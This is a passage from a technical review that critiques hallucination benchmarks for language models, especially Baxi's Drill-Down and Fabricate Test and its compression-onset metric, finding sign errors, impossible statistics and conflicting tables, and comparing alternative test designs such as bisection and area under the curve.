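The same difficulty affects the experiment closest to a compression test. Chlon and colleagues kept four passages in the prompt and varied how many of them supported the answer, from none to three. This design is good because it changes the amount of evidence but not the number of passages. Going from none to three raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy by 45.6 points, and lowered hallucination by 17.6 points. But the budget fell by 0.375 nats for each supporting passage. The researchers describe this fall as an improvement, although a larger budget is better under their rule. In a table in their appendix, the budget instead rises to 2.95 nats when the average probability reaches 1, where the formula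 for a known correct answer would give zero.

Another experiment measured how much the order of the evidence affects a model's predictions, using 3,059 items with between 3 and 60 passages and 16 orderings of each. The researchers report that the average deviation in probability grew with the logarithm of the number of passages, with a slope of 0.377 for Qwen2-7B. With natural logarithms, which their theory uses, the deviation would grow by 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages. The average deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5, so the slope must be wrong or in different units. Averaging the predictions over the orderings lowered the prediction error for both models tested, but this is mathematically guaranteed whenever the predictions vary.

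The final experiment tested the answering rule on 528 new items with a version of Gemma-2-9B that the researchers had trained further on similar questions. The model abstained on 24.1 per cent of the items, and the researchers report a hallucination rate of 0.0 to 0.7 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was only 80.5 per cent, so about 78 of roughly 401 answers were wrong. The researchers note that they measured accuracy on the original task and hallucination with a yes-or-no check, but they do not explain how so many wrong answers passed the check. The rule's decisions agreed with the reference on 96.2 per cent of items, though this result is less impressive because the budget calculation used the correct answers.

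Chlon and colleagues say their method needs a verdict that someone can check, a reliable reference and evidence that means the same in any order. In the plain-language summary of *Predictable Compression Failures*, they say they do not aim to solve all hallucination in open-ended writing. Two of the three uses they propose also need a database or similar tool to supply the correct verdict before the model answers, and a system with such a tool could return that verdict directly. The third use, checking a draft such as computer code before releasing it, is more practical.

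### A dip in the middle of the scale

In the Compression-Decay Comprehension Test, models appear to fail in the middle of the scale and recover at the end. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain eight concepts, such as photosynthesis, recursion and impressionism, in exactly 35 words. GPT-5.1 shortened each prompt from about 135 words to 69, 27, 13 and 2. Baxi labels the 27-word prompt the middle of his scale, but by word count it is at c = 0.80.

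Three models scored each reply from 0 to 10 for compliance with the word limit and for semantic accuracy, meaning how correct and complete the explanation was. Average compliance was 8.12 with the shortest prompts, 6.54 with the 27-word prompts and 8.03 with the full ones. Baxi reports this U-shape in 70 of 72 combinations of model and concept. Semantic accuracy was only 0.090 higher with the full prompts than with the shortest, and it rose by similar amounts at each step (0.018, 0.021, 0.026 and 0.025), with no sudden jump.

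A curve that dips and recovers could cross a cut-off more than once, but the published numbers are inconsistent about the depth of the dip. A later table lists each model's compliance with the 27-word prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The values range from 0.08 to 0.29 and average 0.18, whereas the earlier average of 6.54 out of 10 is equivalent to 0.65. Baxi gives the average depth of the dip as 0.381, but his three averages imply about 0.15, or about 0.63 if the later table's values replace the middle one.

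The two tables also list different models, and only OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini appear in both. The other six include GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first table, and Phi-4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast in the second. The number of experiments is 72 in some places and 81 in others, although nine models and eight concepts make 72. Because of these conflicts, none of the averages is safe to use until someone recalculates them from the original replies.

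The high score with the shortest prompts is also hard to interpret, because a two-word prompt can't both name a concept and state a 35-word limit. If the limit was only in the prompt, the models can't have been following it with the shortest prompts. If it was also in the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), the models had the same limit at every compression level. That would weaken Baxi's explanation that medium-length prompts bury the limit among other details while full prompts repeat it.

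Baxi tested this explanation by deleting phrases from the system prompt that asked for "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" replies. Average compliance in the later table rose to between 0.95 and 1.00. He calls this test an ablation of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model by rewarding replies people prefer. An ablation would normally compare models with and without that training, but Baxi changed only the prompt. The result may well show that a request for detail competes with a word limit, but it is not evidence about the effects of RLHF.

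Even this result conflicts with Baxi's example. GPT-5 wrote 149 words on impressionism before the change and 24 after it, which he describes as near-perfect compliance. Under his scoring rules, a reply 11 words from the target gets 4 or 5 out of 10. Yet the table gives GPT-5 an average of 1.00 over all eight concepts, including impressionism. A program could have counted the words exactly, so this part of the test did not need model judges.

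A reply can break the word limit without hallucinating. Baxi describes GPT-5's 149-word reply as accurate, while a 35-word reply could meet the limit and still make false claims. Semantic accuracy is closer to what an onset test needs, but it combines false claims with omissions, and the judges agreed on it much less, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.90 for compliance. The concepts are also so familiar that models can explain them from stored knowledge, as Baxi suggests for the formal sciences, where extra context made almost no difference to accuracy. The test therefore gives little information about reliance on the supplied text and none about where false claims begin.

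### Adding misleading text instead of removing evidence

An evaluator can also try to cause hallucination by leaving the question unchanged and adding bad text. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with six open models of one to eight billion parameters, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each test had 16 rounds. The first used the question alone, and each later round added one snippet. In one version the snippets were relevant and mostly true but contained subtle errors, and in the other they were misleading or off-topic.

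Wei and colleagues conclude that hallucination rose steadily and levelled off after five to seven rounds. The rate after the first snippet was already 0.78 to 0.90 with relevant text and 0.88 to 0.96 with irrelevant text. They give no rates for the question alone, so the effect of the first snippet is unknown. With irrelevant text, all six models reached 1.00 by the fifth round. With relevant text, the rise was uneven. Falcon3-7B's rate, for example, rose from 0.82 to 0.98 by round 11 and then fell to 0.90 by round 15.

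The high starting rates may come from the scoring. The program flagged an answer as hallucinated if it failed any of three checks. One check looked for names, numbers or technical terms that were not in the reference answers, so a true answer with an extra detail could fail it. The published rates are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that the researchers used about 50 questions instead of the benchmark's 817. In that case, a rate of 0.90 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.96, which is wide enough to cover most of the later changes with relevant text.

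Some of the results look like errors. In rounds 7 and 15, all ten published scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B match those for Llama3-8B to four decimal places. From round 7 onwards, one measure of similarity to the reference answers is identical for all six models. The program may have scored the added text along with the reply, which could explain the matches because the added text was the same for every model. If so, some of the recorded hallucinations were in the added text rather than in the replies.

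The researchers also claim to have found a sudden point, an "attention-locking" threshold after which hallucinations resist correction. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare the model's attention in each round with its attention to the question alone. The divergence was already about 0.675 after one snippet and settled at about 0.69. With natural logarithms, the highest possible value is ln 2, or 0.693, so the measure had reached its ceiling. As the prompt grows, more of the model's attention falls on positions that did not exist in the first round, which pushes the divergence towards its maximum whether the added text is true or false. The paper also describes no attempt to correct the model's answers.

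Even with better data, the number of added snippets would not be comparable to a compression level. When evidence is removed, the model can abstain, but when false text is added, the model has to reject a claim it has been shown. An experiment could compare the two by keeping the text the same length and replacing the decisive sentence in two ways. In the Tarnvale note, one version would replace the sentence about the factory move with an unrelated fact, and the other would say that the move happened in 1998. A model that answered "1998" would be inventing the date in the first version but repeating the text in the second.

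## What did the Drill-Down and Fabricate Test find, and do its results hold up?

The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT), the source of Hallucination Onset Compression (HOC), removes text in steps and introduces an expert who does not exist. Baxi, who posted the paper in December 2025, concluded that a model's ability to detect errors strongly predicts how robust its knowledge is, while the model's size and type do not. The published numbers do not support that conclusion, and some of them contradict each other.

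### How the test works

In each test, one language model interviews another, the model under test, about a textbook concept such as natural selection or recursion. The model under test receives a reference text on the concept, compressed to one of the five levels from c = 0 to c = 1.

In the "drill-down", the interviewer asks for the core idea, then for an example, and then for a detail that someone could verify. If the model gave the peppered moth as an example of natural selection, the interviewer might then ask when naturalists first recorded the moth's dark form.

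In the fourth turn, the interviewer invents a plausible expert, attributes an opinion or discovery to that person, and asks the model to evaluate it. The interviewer must use academic language and fewer than 50 words, and must not hint that the expert is fictional. In Baxi's sample question, a Professor Eleanor Vance of Cambridge has argued that the model's example fundamentally changed the concept. A cautious model would reply that it has no information about such a professor. If the model instead treats her as real, the interviewer asks a follow-up question in a fifth turn to see whether it commits further to the invention.

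Baxi tested nine models on eight concepts at five levels, for a total of 360 conversations of five turns each, or 1,800 replies. Three model judges (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored every reply from 0 to 1 on two measures, the factual accuracy rate (FAR) and the semantic adherence score (SAS). SAS measures whether the reply is fluent and relevant and answers the question directly, regardless of its accuracy. Each final score is the average of the three judges' scores.

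### Four models passed with no text

The table gives each model's HOC at the cut-off of 0.70, the label Baxi gave it, and the share of its replies that were fluent but inaccurate, which Baxi calls the "danger zone".

| Model | HOC | Fluent but inaccurate replies (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 14.0 | Robust |
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 0.812 to 0.969 | 17.0 | Robust |
| Mistral Medium | 0.812 to 0.969 | 10.0 | Robust |
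| gpt-oss-120b | 0.812 to 0.969 | 23.0 | Competent |
| o3 | 1.000 | 14.0 | Competent |
| Phi-4 | 0.812 to 0.969 | 10.0 | Brittle |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 4.0 | Brittle |
| Llama 4 | 0.812 to 0.969 | 7.5 | Brittle |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 1.5 | Brittle |

Four models had an HOC of 1.000, so they met the cut-off using only stored knowledge or guesses. If they scored at least 0.70 without the text, the text can have raised their accuracy by at most 0.30, since accuracy cannot exceed 1. The actual gain may be much smaller, but HOC does not measure it.

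The test therefore provides little evidence about context reliance. Measuring that would require running the same protocol on concepts absent from the models' training data. Baxi designed the test instead to measure what he calls epistemic robustness, which is whether a model stays accurate as information disappears and false claims appear. He acknowledges that all eight concepts have verifiable facts and are well established in textbooks, and that the results may not carry over to current events, professional fields such as law and medicine, or contested subjects.

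The differences in HOC between models are small. If Baxi averaged HOC over the eight concepts, as the value of 0.969 suggests, failing one level earlier on one concept lowers a model's average by about 0.031. The published averages would then be one, two or six of these steps below a perfect score. Each model had only one conversation per concept at each level, so one badly judged reply could account for a step.

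The judges' instructions include the reference text only when c is below 1, so at c = 1 the judges have to rely on their own knowledge. They can probably check the main facts about natural selection that way, but they are more likely to miss a plausible false date. A score at c = 1 could therefore be higher because the judging was more lenient rather than because the answers were better.

### How the overall index is built

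Baxi ranks the models by a Comprehension Integrity index, which combines HOC with three other measures:

CI = HOC × CRI ÷ (FAR′ + 1 − SAS′).

CRI measures how well a model's replies stay fluent and relevant as the input is compressed. FAR′ is the factual accuracy of its replies when their coherence is poor, and SAS′ is the coherence of its replies when the facts are right.

The highest score was o4-mini's 0.914, just ahead of Grok 4 Fast's 0.911. Mistral Medium scored 0.752, GPT-5 came seventh with 0.534, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 0.468. Three of these five models, including the first and the last, have an HOC of 1.000, so HOC does not distinguish them. Baxi notes this and attributes the gap to the other three measures.

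For o4-mini, HOC is 1.000, so CRI divided by (FAR′ + 1 − SAS′) must equal 0.914. Many combinations would produce that figure. To take invented values, CRI = 0.64, FAR′ = 0.50 and SAS′ = 0.80 give

1.000 × 0.64 ÷ (0.50 + 0.20) = 0.914.

If more of the model's incoherent replies had been factually correct, so that FAR′ was 0.70 instead, the index would fall to 0.64 ÷ 0.90, or 0.71. The model would score lower despite being more accurate.

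Baxi describes FAR′ and SAS′ as penalties for a mismatch between fluency and accuracy. A true but garbled reply is one such mismatch, and it may be a real fault in a system that has to explain things to people. But the formula does not penalise the opposite mismatch, a fluent falsehood, which Baxi considers the most dangerous kind of output. By his descriptions, such a reply is too coherent to count towards FAR′ and too inaccurate to count towards SAS′, and its fluency can raise CRI. Only HOC could register it, and HOC is at its maximum for four of the nine models.

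The index also has no fixed maximum. A model with CRI = 0.90, FAR′ = 0.30 and SAS′ = 0.95 would score 2.57, so a score of 0.914 is not 91.4 per cent of a perfect result. If FAR′ is an average over incoherent replies, a model that never gave an incoherent reply would have no FAR′. Setting the missing value to 0 would give that model a very high score, and setting it to 1 would give it a low one.

### The main correlation points the other way

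Baxi's central claim rests on the rank correlation between accuracy on each turn and the index. A correlation of 1 would mean that the nine models came in the same order on both measures, and −1 that the order was reversed.

| Turn | Task | Correlation of FAR with the index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the core idea | −0.533 | 0.139 |
| 2 | Give an example | −0.533 | 0.139 |
| 3 | Give a verifiable detail | −0.483 | 0.187 |
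| 4 | Evaluate the invented expert | −0.817 | 0.007 |
| 5 | Respond to the follow-up | −0.167 | 0.668 |

Baxi takes the turn 4 value of −0.817 as evidence that models which reject the invented expert have higher index scores. But the judges give accurate replies a high FAR, so the negative sign means models with more accurate replies on turn 4 tended to have lower index scores. The arithmetic seems sound, since −0.817 is a possible value for nine models and the p-value matches it. The interpretation is wrong, unless the FAR scores ran in the opposite direction from the rubric.

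*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) suggests that they might have. It repeats the figure of −0.817 but expands FAR as "Fabrication Acceptance Rate", for which lower is better. Under that definition, a negative correlation would support his conclusion. But the definition does not fit the original test, because the correlations are also negative in the first three turns, which contain no fabrication to accept. HOC also requires FAR to be at least 0.70, so under the new definition a model would pass by accepting fabrications.

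The index formula offers a simpler explanation. FAR′ is in the denominator, so greater accuracy in some replies lowers the index, which could produce negative correlations on every turn. A positive correlation would not have been strong evidence for Baxi's claim either. The index and the turn scores come from the same conversations, so they are partly linked from the start, just as a student's mark on one exam question is related to the mark for the whole exam.

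Baxi goes further and calls error detection the critical bottleneck, rather than knowledge retrieval, which turn 3 is meant to test. His main text gives the turn 3 correlation as positive 0.53, but his full results give it as −0.483. Even with the signs settled, nine models are too few to establish that turn 4 matters more than turn 3. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the turn 3 correlation runs from −0.87 to 0.27, which includes the turn 4 value.

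### Correct rejections may have lost marks

The scoring of turn 4 could also have made the correlation negative. In that turn, the interviewer asks the model to evaluate Professor Vance's thesis. If the model replies that it can find no trace of her and will not assess a thesis it cannot verify, a judge should give the reply a high score for accuracy. But the judge might not give it the top score for adherence, which the rubric reserves for replies that directly address the prompt. A model that accepted the professor as real and praised her work in polished prose would score well on adherence.

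If judges scored rejections this way, a correct rejection would lower the index in three ways. Its low adherence would reduce CRI. It would also count as accurate but incoherent, which would raise FAR′ and reduce SAS′. If rejections changed the invented values above to CRI = 0.60, FAR′ = 0.65 and SAS′ = 0.70, the index would drop from 0.914 to 0.63.

The evidence for this hypothesis is circumstantial. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last on the index although it had the smallest share of fluent but inaccurate replies. Arena reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series far outperformed other companies' models at challenging the premise in BullshitBench, a separate test of 100 nonsensical questions in fields such as medicine and law. That result is for the series as a whole, one of the three judges was a Claude model, and a nonsensical question differs from a sensible one about an invented professor.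 Still, one would expect a model from a family known for rejecting false premises to do well on turn 4.

One of Baxi's examples weighs against the hypothesis. He reports that at c = 0.75, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fragmented replies with obvious fabrications, averaging 0.31 for adherence and 0.22 for accuracy. If those replies were typical, the model came last because its replies were poor. The code repository is meant to include every judge's individual scores, so anyone with access could check whether accurate replies on turn 4 received low adherence scores.

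*RefusalBench* (2025) avoids the problem by fixing the correct response to each question in advance. When a question asks what something cost and the text mentions only an undisclosed sum, the correct response is a refusal, marked as due to missing information. The benchmark also includes questions with harmless false premises, which a model should answer anyway. One question asks for the population of New York but calls the city the capital of Brazil. The text gives the city's population, so that is the correct answer. A model that rejected every suspicious question would therefore not earn full marks. For the invented expert, an evaluator could similarly record whether each model rejected her, expressed doubt or accepted her, without scoring adherence.

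Such a record would also be clearer than an accuracy score, because a model can assess the thesis correctly while treating Professor Vance as a real person. If the thesis attributed to her were that peppered moths disprove natural selection, a reply explaining why it was wrong would contain mostly true claims and score well on FAR, even though the model had not detected that she was invented.

The difficulty of the trap varies too. The interviewer builds it from the example the model gave on turn 2, so different models face different fabrications. Baxi acknowledges that he did not control for difficulty, and that a model might accept the expert because it is willing to follow instructions rather than because it can't spot the error. *PhantomBench* (2026) controls its inventions more carefully. It makes new concepts by combining words and word fragments from existing ones, discards any that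 appear in a web-scale collection of text, and asks about the rest in prompts of varying difficulty. That filter would discard the name Eleanor Vance, which belongs to the main character of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*.

### Other figures that conflict

Baxi's example of a fluent but inaccurate model is o4-mini, whose replies at c = 1 averaged 0.87 for adherence and 0.63 for accuracy. But o4-mini has an HOC of 1.000, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.70 at c = 1. The HOC and the accuracy average could both be right if Baxi calculated the HOC from the first three turns and the average from all five. The replies about the invented expert would then have averaged at most about 0.53 for accuracy. If he used the same turns for both, one of the figures is wrong.

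Claude Haiku 4.5's figures are even harder to reconcile. Its average accuracy was 0.22 with a quarter of the text, but its HOC of 1.000 requires an accuracy of at least 0.70 with no text. The HOC formula allows such a recovery, but an improvement of that size would be striking. Baxi might again have included different turns in the two calculations.

Baxi also reports that the judges' scores had a variance of 0.370 for replies with an average accuracy between 0.4 and 0.6. That is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if two of the three judges gave 0 and 1 and the third kept the average within that range, the variance would be at most 0.28. The figure may be a standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If so, the average would not show how much the judges disagreed. Scores of 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87 for the same reply, for example, have a standard deviation of 0.37.

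The total of 1,800 replies is inconsistent with the protocol. It equals nine models times eight concepts, five levels and five turns, but the fifth turn was supposed to take place only if the model accepted the invented expert. Either all nine models accepted her in all 360 conversations, or the fifth turn was not conditional. The shares of fluent but inaccurate replies suggest that Baxi counted five turns every time. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of 1.5 per cent is exactly three replies out of 200, the total for five turns per conversation. Four turns would give 160 replies, and no whole number out of 160 rounds to 1.5 per cent. If the fifth turn was unconditional, models that had rejected the expert also answered a follow-up about her, and their scores on that turn do not measure commitment to a falsehood.

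The labels are also unreliable. Some models' labels do not match Baxi's score bands. The later paper replaces "Robust", "Competent" and "Brittle" with "Stable", "Brittle-Recoverable" and "Non-Recoverable", but presents the new labels as results of the same test. It also lists different judges (o3-mini, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen 3), with a kappa of about 0.69 to 0.75 instead of 0.82 for accuracy and 0.79 for adherence. Some of these details might belong to a third test, since Baxi cites two papers for them. If they do describe the DDFT, Grok 4 Fast was both a judge and one of the models tested.

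Baxi acknowledges that the initial submission miscalculated HOC and says that the repository contains corrected rankings. He also published checksums, short codes used to detect whether a file has changed since its release, but these can't confirm that the calculations in it are right. Someone would have to recalculate the results from the judges' scores to resolve the remaining conflicts.

### Size, architecture and two systems

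According to Baxi, robustness is unrelated to a model's size and architecture. The correlation between the index and the logarithm of model size was 0.083. With nine models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong negative relationship, a strong positive one, or none. Baxi accepts that the small number of models limits this conclusion, and suggests comparing models of different sizes from the same family.

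The model sizes themselves are doubtful. Baxi lists GPT-5 at 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and o4-mini at 25 billion, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model. GPT-3, released in 2020, has a published size of 175 billion parameters.

The comparison of vendors is weaker still. Four of the nine models came from OpenAI and the other five from five different companies, so only OpenAI's models show how much scores vary within a company. Baxi gives a p-value of 0.321 for this comparison, but his test statistic of 1.24 would give about 0.46 with six companies. His p-value for the comparison with MMLU, the exam benchmark, also appears to be wrong. For six models and a correlation of 0.12, it should be about 0.82 rather than 0.68. Both results remain non-significant after correction, but six models are too few to show that the DDFT measures something distinct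 from ordinary exam performance, because the confidence interval for that correlation covers most of the possible range, from about −0.77 to 0.85.

Baxi explains his results with an analogy in which a "Semantic System" produces fluent text and an "Epistemic Verifier" checks whether it is true. If both fail, the reply is incoherent and wrong, so a reader can see the problem. If only the verifier fails, the reply is wrong but reads well. He does not claim that models are structured this way internally.

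The models with the highest index scores produced more fluent falsehoods, which Baxi did not expect. The share of fluent falsehoods averaged 13.7 per cent for the "Robust" models and 5.75 per cent for the "Brittle" ones. Baxi concludes that the better models have more independent systems, and that a high rate of fluent falsehoods is a sign of architectural sophistication. This conclusion goes beyond an analogy, and his account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If the "Brittle" models had produced more of them, he could have said that they had weaker verifiers.

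There are more ordinary explanations. The index does not directly penalise fluent falsehoods, so models that produce them can still rank highly. The rate also mixes how often a model is wrong with how often it is fluent when wrong. If eight of a model's 200 replies are both inaccurate and fluent, its rate is 4 per cent whether it gave 20 inaccurate replies or 100. In the second case the model is wrong half the time, but most of its errors are easy to notice. Testing the two-system account would require at least the share of *inaccurate* replies that were fluent. An intervention that changed accuracy without affecting fluency, or the reverse, would also help.

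### Which results are still useful

The best-supported result is that several models could explain familiar textbook concepts fairly accurately without a reference text. It still depends on scores from three model judges, which no human has checked, as Baxi acknowledges. The reported shares of fluent but inaccurate replies are also plausible, and their group averages are correct. They support the modest conclusion that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, though they need the same human check. The index ranking and the claim about error detection are not a sound basis for choosing a model unless a recalculation supports them.

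The protocol is more useful than its results. It combines several compression levels and an invented claim in the same set of conversations, so an evaluator could use it to test whether a model becomes easier to mislead as it loses evidence. Baxi's published analysis instead correlates turn 4 with the overall index. A more direct analysis would plot how often each model accepts the invented expert at each compression level, using the same experts for every model.

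All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to the invented expert. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, dates o4-mini to April 2025 and GPT-5.2 to 11 December, less than three weeks before Baxi posted his paper. The way models responded to false premises was changing during that period. Models from every vendor accepted nonsense in BullshitBench at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's models began to challenge it more than 70 per cent of the time.

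The paper's public record lists one version, dated 29 December 2025 and under review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. No independent replication appears to have been published. The 2026 follow-up repeats the disputed correlation without addressing its sign.

The sign has practical consequences in that follow-up, because Baxi proposes using the DDFT to help decide how much money an AI agent may control. His formula for the robustness score is

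ER = (FAR + 1 − ECR) ÷ 2,

where ECR is an "Epistemic Collapse Ratio". Taken literally, with FAR as the rate at which a model accepts fabrications, the formula would give more financial authority to models that are easier to fool. Baxi notes that he uses 1 − FAR in practice, which corrects this. But if someone then entered the accuracy scores from the original test, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 would receive only 0.10 for that part of the formula, and a model with an accuracy of 0.20 would receive 0.80.

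## What does a threshold show that a pass-fail test does not, and what does it cost?

Suppose Model P and Model Q both score 0.92 with the full text. Both pass a test that uses only the full text and a cut-off of 0.70. At c = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, P scores 0.66, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45, while Q scores 0.88, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.45. P first fails with a quarter of the text missing, and Q with three quarters missing. A company that trims documents to save money could remove half of each document for Q, but could not safely remove even a quarter for P.

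Each level is still a pass-fail test, and the threshold is the level where the result changes. If the company knew that it would always remove half the text, a single test at c = 0.5 would separate the two models equally well with a fifth of the testing. The extra levels are worth testing when the amount of text will vary in use, or when someone still has to decide how much to remove.

### Two meanings of "binary"

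Baxi presents Hallucination Onset Compression (HOC) as an improvement on "binary pass/fail assessments" because it shows when a model fails as well as whether it does. "Binary" here means testing one condition and reporting a pass or a fail, but it can also mean marking each answer right or wrong. CAVEWOMAN is binary only in the second sense, because it used five levels of word removal but marked every answer right or wrong. The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT) is binary in neither sense, because it uses five levels and gives partial credit.

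*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) objects to right-or-wrong marking. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average. However unsure the model is, some guess always has a better expected score than abstaining. A model that never admits uncertainty will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it and never hallucinates.

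Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine used pass-fail marking and gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, might give some. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this marking is why hallucination persists after training. Their proof concerns the best strategy for taking a test, so it does not measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such tests.

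Adding compression levels does not remove the incentive to guess, and may increase its effects. As the text shrinks, a model is uncertain more often, so its score depends more on whether it guesses. In the invented results used earlier to separate false claims from abstentions, Model X often abstained and Model Y nearly always answered. Both got 90 of 100 questions right with the full text, but at c = 0.75 Y got 12 more right than X.

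Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is its chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

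At c = 0.5, Model X gave 62 correct answers and 7 hallucinations, and Model Y gave 72 and 26. Without a penalty, Y leads by 72 points to 62. With a penalty of 1 point per hallucination, X leads by 55 to 46, and with a penalty of 3 points, X leads by 41 to −6. This rescoring only illustrates the arithmetic, because a model that knew about the penalty might have answered fewer questions. A proper test would state the target in the prompt and rerun every compression level for each target. The evaluator would also need a new cut-off, since 0.70 means something different once answers can lose points.

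### What the extra levels cost

The full DDFT took about 27,000 calls to language models and cost $2,847 at Microsoft Azure's November 2025 prices, according to Baxi, or about 3,000 calls and $316 for each of the nine models. The protocol itself seems to need only 14,400 calls, because each of the 1,800 turns requires one question from the interviewer, one reply and, if the three judges score accuracy and adherence separately, six judgements. Baxi does not break down the total, but failed calls and the extra runs for comparing different numbers of levels may account for the rest.

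Checking the judges would cost more than running the test. Baxi estimates that human experts would charge $10 to score each reply, or about $18,000 for all 1,800. At that price, a random sample of 180 replies would cost $1,800, which is affordable for a test whose conclusions depend on the judges.

Spreading a fixed number of questions over several levels also makes each score less certain. A score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 questions at one level, but about 9 points with 100 questions at each of five levels. A single-level test is therefore more reliable for a yes-or-no decision about one known condition.

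Measuring a threshold requires a compressor, which a pass-fail test on the full text does not, and the resulting onset applies only to the compression method used. Both kinds of test need a cut-off, and often a judge. Reducing the curve to one number also discards most of the information the evaluator collected. A model that scores 0.69 at c = 0.75 and one that scores 0.10 can have the same onset, although the first barely misses the cut-off and the second gets almost everything wrong.

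### Whether three levels are enough

Baxi suggests saving money by testing fewer levels, because versions of the DDFT with three and ten levels ranked the models almost exactly as the five-level version did. He does not say which score produced these rankings, but it was probably the composite Comprehension Integrity index, since the paper's only published ranking uses it.

HOC has little influence on the index ranking. Dividing each model's published index by its HOC removes HOC from the formula and changes the order in only two places. Grok 4 Fast moves ahead of o4-mini, and gpt-oss-120b moves ahead of Mistral Medium. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that three or five levels measure HOC well.

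HOC values can also change without changing the models' ranking. If one concept at 0.75 accounts for Grok 4 Fast's average of 0.969, a three-level test would lower that average to 0.938. A model with two such concepts would fall from 0.938 to 0.875 and still rank below Grok.

The agreement of 0.978 reported for the ten-level version is also doubtful. Baxi measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Nine models form 36 pairs, and reversing a single pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.944, so two rankings without ties cannot produce a value of 0.978.

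### Searching for the onset by bisection

Bisection locates a crossing with fewer levels than an even grid. The evaluator first tests c = 0 and c = 1. If the model passes at 0 and fails at 1, the evaluator tests the midpoint, then searches between 0.5 and 1 after a pass or between 0 and 0.5 after a failure. Each further test halves the interval. Six levels place the onset within a sixteenth of the scale, whereas an even grid would need 17.

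Model Q would pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.75, and the search would then test 0.625. If Q scored 0.73 at that level and 0.68 at 0.6875, its onset would lie between levels 0.625 and 0.6875.

An early mistake can make the search miss the onset. Suppose a model's true accuracy at c = 0.5 is 0.72 and the evaluator asks 100 questions. The model then has about a 29 per cent chance of scoring below the 0.70 cut-off. If it does, the search moves to the lower half of the scale and stays there, even if the true onset is at 0.7. Asking more questions whenever a score is close to the cut-off reduces this risk, but the search then saves less work.

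Bisection also assumes that accuracy never recovers as more text is removed. In the earlier example, where accuracy dips and recovers (0.90, 0.60, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.50), the search would test 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. It would place the onset above 0.75 and never test 0.25, where the model fails. With a U-shaped curve, like the one Baxi reports for compliance with a word limit, the model could pass at both ends, and the search would stop without finding the dip.

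A safer plan is to test a coarse grid first, then bisect only the interval where the score crosses the cut-off. With Baxi's grid, this takes seven levels, one more than pure bisection needs for the same precision, and it shows the curve's rough shape.

### Area under the curve and the two-ended test

Averaging accuracy over the whole scale avoids choosing a cut-off. This average equals the area under the degradation curve, and with five evenly spaced levels it is approximately

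area = 0.25 × [A(0)/2 + A(0.25) + A(0.5) + A(0.75) + A(1)/2].

The table adds two more invented models to P and Q, again with a cut-off of 0.70.

| Model | Scores from c = 0 to c = 1 | First failure | A(0) − A(1) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.92, 0.66, 0.58, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Q | 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.62, 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.92, 0.92, 0.69, 0.69, 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
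| S | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | None | 0 | 0.75 |

The area distinguishes P from Q but not Q from R, which scores higher than Q early on and lower in the middle. It also gives the same value to S, which does not benefit from the text. However, the area is more stable than an onset. With 100 questions per level, its margin of error is about 0.04, and a score that moves from 0.71 to 0.69 hardly changes it but could shift an onset by a whole level.

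In the DDFT, Baxi already calculates the area under the curve for fluency and relevance, as the part of his index called CRI. He could calculate the same measure for factual accuracy from the existing scores, without any more calls.

Testing only c = 0 and c = 1, as the Hallucination Dependence Index does, takes two fifths as many model runs as testing five levels. These two levels are enough to distinguish S from P, Q and R because they show whether the text helps at all. They cannot distinguish P, Q and R from one another, because these models lose the same amount of accuracy but at different values of c.

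### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a useful comparison because METR has published far more about their weaknesses than anyone has about those of compression thresholds. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR's fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a chosen rate.

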